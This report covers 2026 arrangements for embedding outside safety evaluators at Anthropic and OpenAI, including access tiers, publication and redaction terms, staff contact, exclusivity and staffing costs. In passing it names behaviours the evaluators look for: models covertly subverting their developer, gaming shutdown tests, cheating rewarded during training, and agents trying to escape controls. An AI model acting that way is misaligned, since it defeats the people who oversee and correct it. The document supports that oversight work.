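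The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives the outside auditor's reports and must see that the company fixes any problems. This could stop managers from hiding a bad report, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

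Congress is considering one such law, the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Licensing and reporting would give the federal government more control over auditors than Illinois has, but developers would still hire them.

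## How outside evaluators are placed inside AI companies

Developers still choose their own auditors under these rules, so an evaluator's independence depends heavily on the terms it can negotiate. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators inside the company with about as much access as an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By late November both companies had reached agreements with evaluators, but on very different terms.

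Evaluators inside the company can learn things that they couldn't learn by testing the finished model. For example, a model may let people shut it down during a test because it is safe, or because its developer trained it to do well on that kind of test. John Steidley of the safety organisation Palisade Research said that outsiders need to see material such as training data to tell which, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

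### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

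METR is in the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is a sensible way to test whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in its first report. SecureBio's published terms don't let a developer cut unfavourable results. If Anthropic withheld approval because of such a result, SecureBio would have to break either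 its own terms or Anthropic's, unless their contract makes an exception.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. In October, Faculty still had less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. By that standard, SecureBio doesn't yet have enough freedom to publish. Faculty's independence is also open to question, because Anthropic will pay for its work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going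 rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would bar an embedded evaluator that has other significant business with the developer. The joint business gives Accenture a reason to want Anthropic's products to sell, even though Accenture has many other clients and Anthropic's fees are therefore probably a small part of its income.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the wording, and *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (Infobae, 2026) describes what each organisation will examine.

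| Organisation | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and OpenAI's ability to detect such behaviour | METR sets its own priorities for the first assessment; the second was still under discussion |
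| Transluce | Whether the safety evaluations OpenAI runs after training are good enough | In 2027, Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results in release decisions |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding success. It can accidentally reward cheating, so an evaluator may learn more from records of a training run than from the finished model.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three.

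Goodfire's role is closest to consulting. It mainly helps OpenAI monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but if it later vouched for a training run it had helped fix, it would be judging its own work.

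Critics say the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves the members of research teams and can choose which staff they meet. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo itself has confirmed the limits on staff contact. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not given evaluators employee-level access, though he welcomes the pilot and considers the evaluators credible. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the agreements to the White House accord, which calls for independent assessment but does not specify how much access is required.

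Google, Meta and xAI signed the same accord, but reports up to late November describe embedded evaluators only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta had earlier joined those two companies in the process behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report's acknowledgements don't mention xAI. METR says the process involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than previous outside evaluations. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

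### Who decides what to examine

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Apollo's agreement follows that approach by listing the claims in advance. It also restricts Apollo to models and periods that both sides have agreed on.

The choice of which months to examine can determine what an evaluator finds. Suppose a developer's models misbehaved in three of the past 12 months, and an evaluator may examine four months of records. A developer that knew which months were bad could offer four of the other nine. If the evaluator picked four months at random, it would have about a 75% chance of including at least one bad month. A random choice would rule out this kind of selection, though negotiating the period doesn't mean that OpenAI is hiding anything.

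METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does. It can choose what to look for within the selected training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. In October, METR published a proposal that independent experimenters should ideally have an employee's access to code and infrastructure, and its access at OpenAI is narrower than that. OpenAI selected the training run, but it used a clear criterion, its largest reinforcement-learning run, which leaves little room for picking a flattering example.

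Apollo also accepted that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information just because it was unfavourable. Apollo would have trouble enforcing that promise, because it can't inspect what it hasn't received, and a record of bad behaviour during training may also contain real trade secrets. OpenAI could give Apollo a full list of relevant records, marking which ones it withheld and why, so that Apollo could at least report how many were missing.

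### The dispute over publication

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

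Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

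Both replies leave room for disagreement over what counts as confidential. Another of Reuters' sources said that the information companies most want to protect often overlaps with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model learned to deceive because of a particular reward in training. The developer might have a good commercial reason to keep that reward secret, but if the evaluator's report leaves it out, readers see only an unsupported or vague accusation.

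The terms differ in how much an evaluator can say about such a gap:

| Arrangement | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Sensitive information, from a public version that was already only a broad summary | They could not disclose redactions independently |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Information in narrow categories defined beforehand | METR can describe the redactions and say whether they were justified |
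| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The two nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo's terms are better because Apollo can warn readers when a redaction weakens the evidence.

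METR has the strongest terms at Anthropic. The redaction categories are fixed in advance, which makes it harder for Anthropic to call something confidential after seeing that it is embarrassing. METR can also dispute a redaction publicly, which gives Anthropic a reason not to remove too much. However, the categories need to be public, or at least very clear, because readers can't judge whether a redaction was narrow without knowing the rule. METR says its report will describe the scope, access and limitations of its work, as Reuters later reported.

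There is some evidence that METR will use its freedom to criticize. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report and said the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of staff about their use of Anthropic's model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access five months later, though one case can't show that critics are always safe from retaliation.

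### What employees can tell evaluators

Documents don't record everything, so evaluators also need to talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the risk that models pursue unintended goals. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to authorised OpenAI employees whom the company selects, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo has to send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

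Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having rumours or confused recollections published. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and no document mentions the conversation. If OpenAI declines to attest to the account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't publish the account.

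The rules on contact became more sensitive in the autumn, when OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

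OpenAI disputed that characterisation, saying it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. The public statements don't show what information the employees shared or whether they had permission, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule, employees who don't know what they're allowed to share may avoid evaluators altogether. Written permission to discuss specified subjects would help, as would a promise not to punish honest mistakes about what that permission covers.

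METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Evaluators and the two companies are discussing a measure to prevent leaks that could make such interviews difficult, under which a developer's employees might observe embedded teams as they work. OpenAI's staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site in the summer pilot. An escort can stop someone from photographing a screen, but an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager while another employee is listening. The developer could require escorts for work on its systems but not for interviews.

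### Payment and separate teams

Anthropic pays Accenture, but it has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own money. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to its report, quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Outside funding avoids dependence on a developer's fees, but it limits the work to organisations that can raise it. Published accounts of OpenAI's November agreements give little detail about who pays.

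Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still need a viable business model. The common fund and other arrangements described earlier could provide one, but neither company's agreements set up such a fund.

An evaluator with several clients must also keep some of its own staff separate from each other. The METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which means restricted even within METR. These levels cover funding and relationships with developers as well as technical secrets.

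A wall between evaluation teams can lower the quality of their work. If the team at Anthropic finds a new kind of failure, it may be unable to tell a METR team elsewhere to look for it. Evaluators could agree beforehand on a short list of general lessons that teams may share, such as that a type of test proved unreliable, without saying whose model was involved. However, there are so few developers that even an anonymous lesson may reveal its source.

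Evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that a developer must not see before testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that external evaluation needs to protect both sides' privacy. Company laptops help keep a developer's secrets on its premises, but they may also let the developer see an evaluator's questions or draft findings. An evaluator can better protect a secret test by preparing it on its own computers and running it on the developer's systems only when ready to reveal the questions.

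### Working at two developers at once

The rule proposed in the talks would bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Its effects would differ greatly depending on whether it applied to individuals or to whole organisations.

The rule is fairly easy to defend for individuals. Someone who reads OpenAI's training plans in the morning might reveal one at Anthropic in the afternoon, even without meaning to. But the rule wouldn't stop that person from moving to a rival the next month unless it included a cooling-off period. That would leave a specialist with scarce skills unable to do embedded work until the period ended.

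The rule would be much more damaging if it applied to whole organisations. METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026, so it would have had to give up one of those agreements.

Suppose five developers each need two evaluators, which makes ten places, and there are four suitable organisations:

| Most developers per organisation | Places the four could fill | Organisations needed for all ten places |
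|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 10 |
| Two | 8 | 5 |
| Three | 12 | 4 |

The four can cover all ten places only if each may work at up to three developers. These figures don't account for conflicts of interest, which can cause shortages of the kind that Hall's condition is used to detect. If three of the four have a disqualifying tie to the same developer, that developer can have only one evaluator, so at most nine places can be filled, however many developers each evaluator may work at.

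If a developer doesn't renew an exclusive placement after a harsh report, the evaluator also loses all of its embedded work. An evaluator with three placements would still have two. An exclusivity rule meant to protect trade secrets could therefore make evaluators more reluctant to criticise developers.

Expertise would suffer too. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can gather specialists in scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, and spread their work across several developers. It says this works only if outside assessments become normal, rather than a one-off arrangement with one cooperative company. An organisation that works with several developers can also notice when a problem that one of them considers unusual occurs at the others too.

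Banning simultaneous work only for individuals would keep most of these benefits. If each placement lasts four months, like Apollo's, one team could do three a year. Four teams of six, or 24 people in total, could do 12 placements a year, enough to cover the ten places without anyone working at two developers at once.

With a four-month cooling-off period after every placement, each team could average only one and a half placements a year, so the ten places would need seven teams, or 42 people. Between placements, evaluators could still write up findings or develop tests that don't use a developer's secrets. If developers instead wanted two six-person teams in place all year, ten places would take 60 people even without a cooling-off period.

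### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that METR's team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal reviews, training records and test results. He calls the arrangement a real step forward but wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the access and hopes it becomes standard.

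Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that those examiners come in larger teams, rotate their staff and follow procedures developed over decades. They also work for a regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

A small team can check a random sample instead of reading every record. If it finds no violations in 300 randomly chosen records, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records contain one, however many records there are. This helps show whether staff routinely follow a rule. It is much less useful for detecting rare disasters, since 1% of a million records is still 10,000, and one of them could describe an agent trying to escape its controls. To find rare events, the team has to search for warning signs,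 which takes more skill and depends on knowing what to look for.

A small team can quickly run out of time. In the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, after only two days of planning, and didn't get a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. More time on site and complete data on the first day would have helped.

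More staff would also cost more. Ten of the basic audits that Brundage and colleagues priced would cost $3 million to $6 million, but embedded teams could cost much more. If each evaluator costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, a team of six would cost $600,000 for four months, the top of the range for one basic audit, and $1.8 million for a full year. Ten teams working all year would cost $18 million. That is a small sum for the companies under review, but METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, so the money for each extra team would have to come from elsewhere.

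Extra people and money won't help much with questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in her own name. She worries that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. Companies don't usually make standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The Frontier Model Forum also describes outside assessment as a relatively new field.

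Embedded evaluators can already check narrower claims, such as whether a developer monitored all the agents it said it monitored. They can also study the broader risks and publish their reasoning so that others can find mistakes in it. Until there are better methods, a developer that hires more evaluators to study the broader risks should expect them to disagree, and should let them publish their disagreements.
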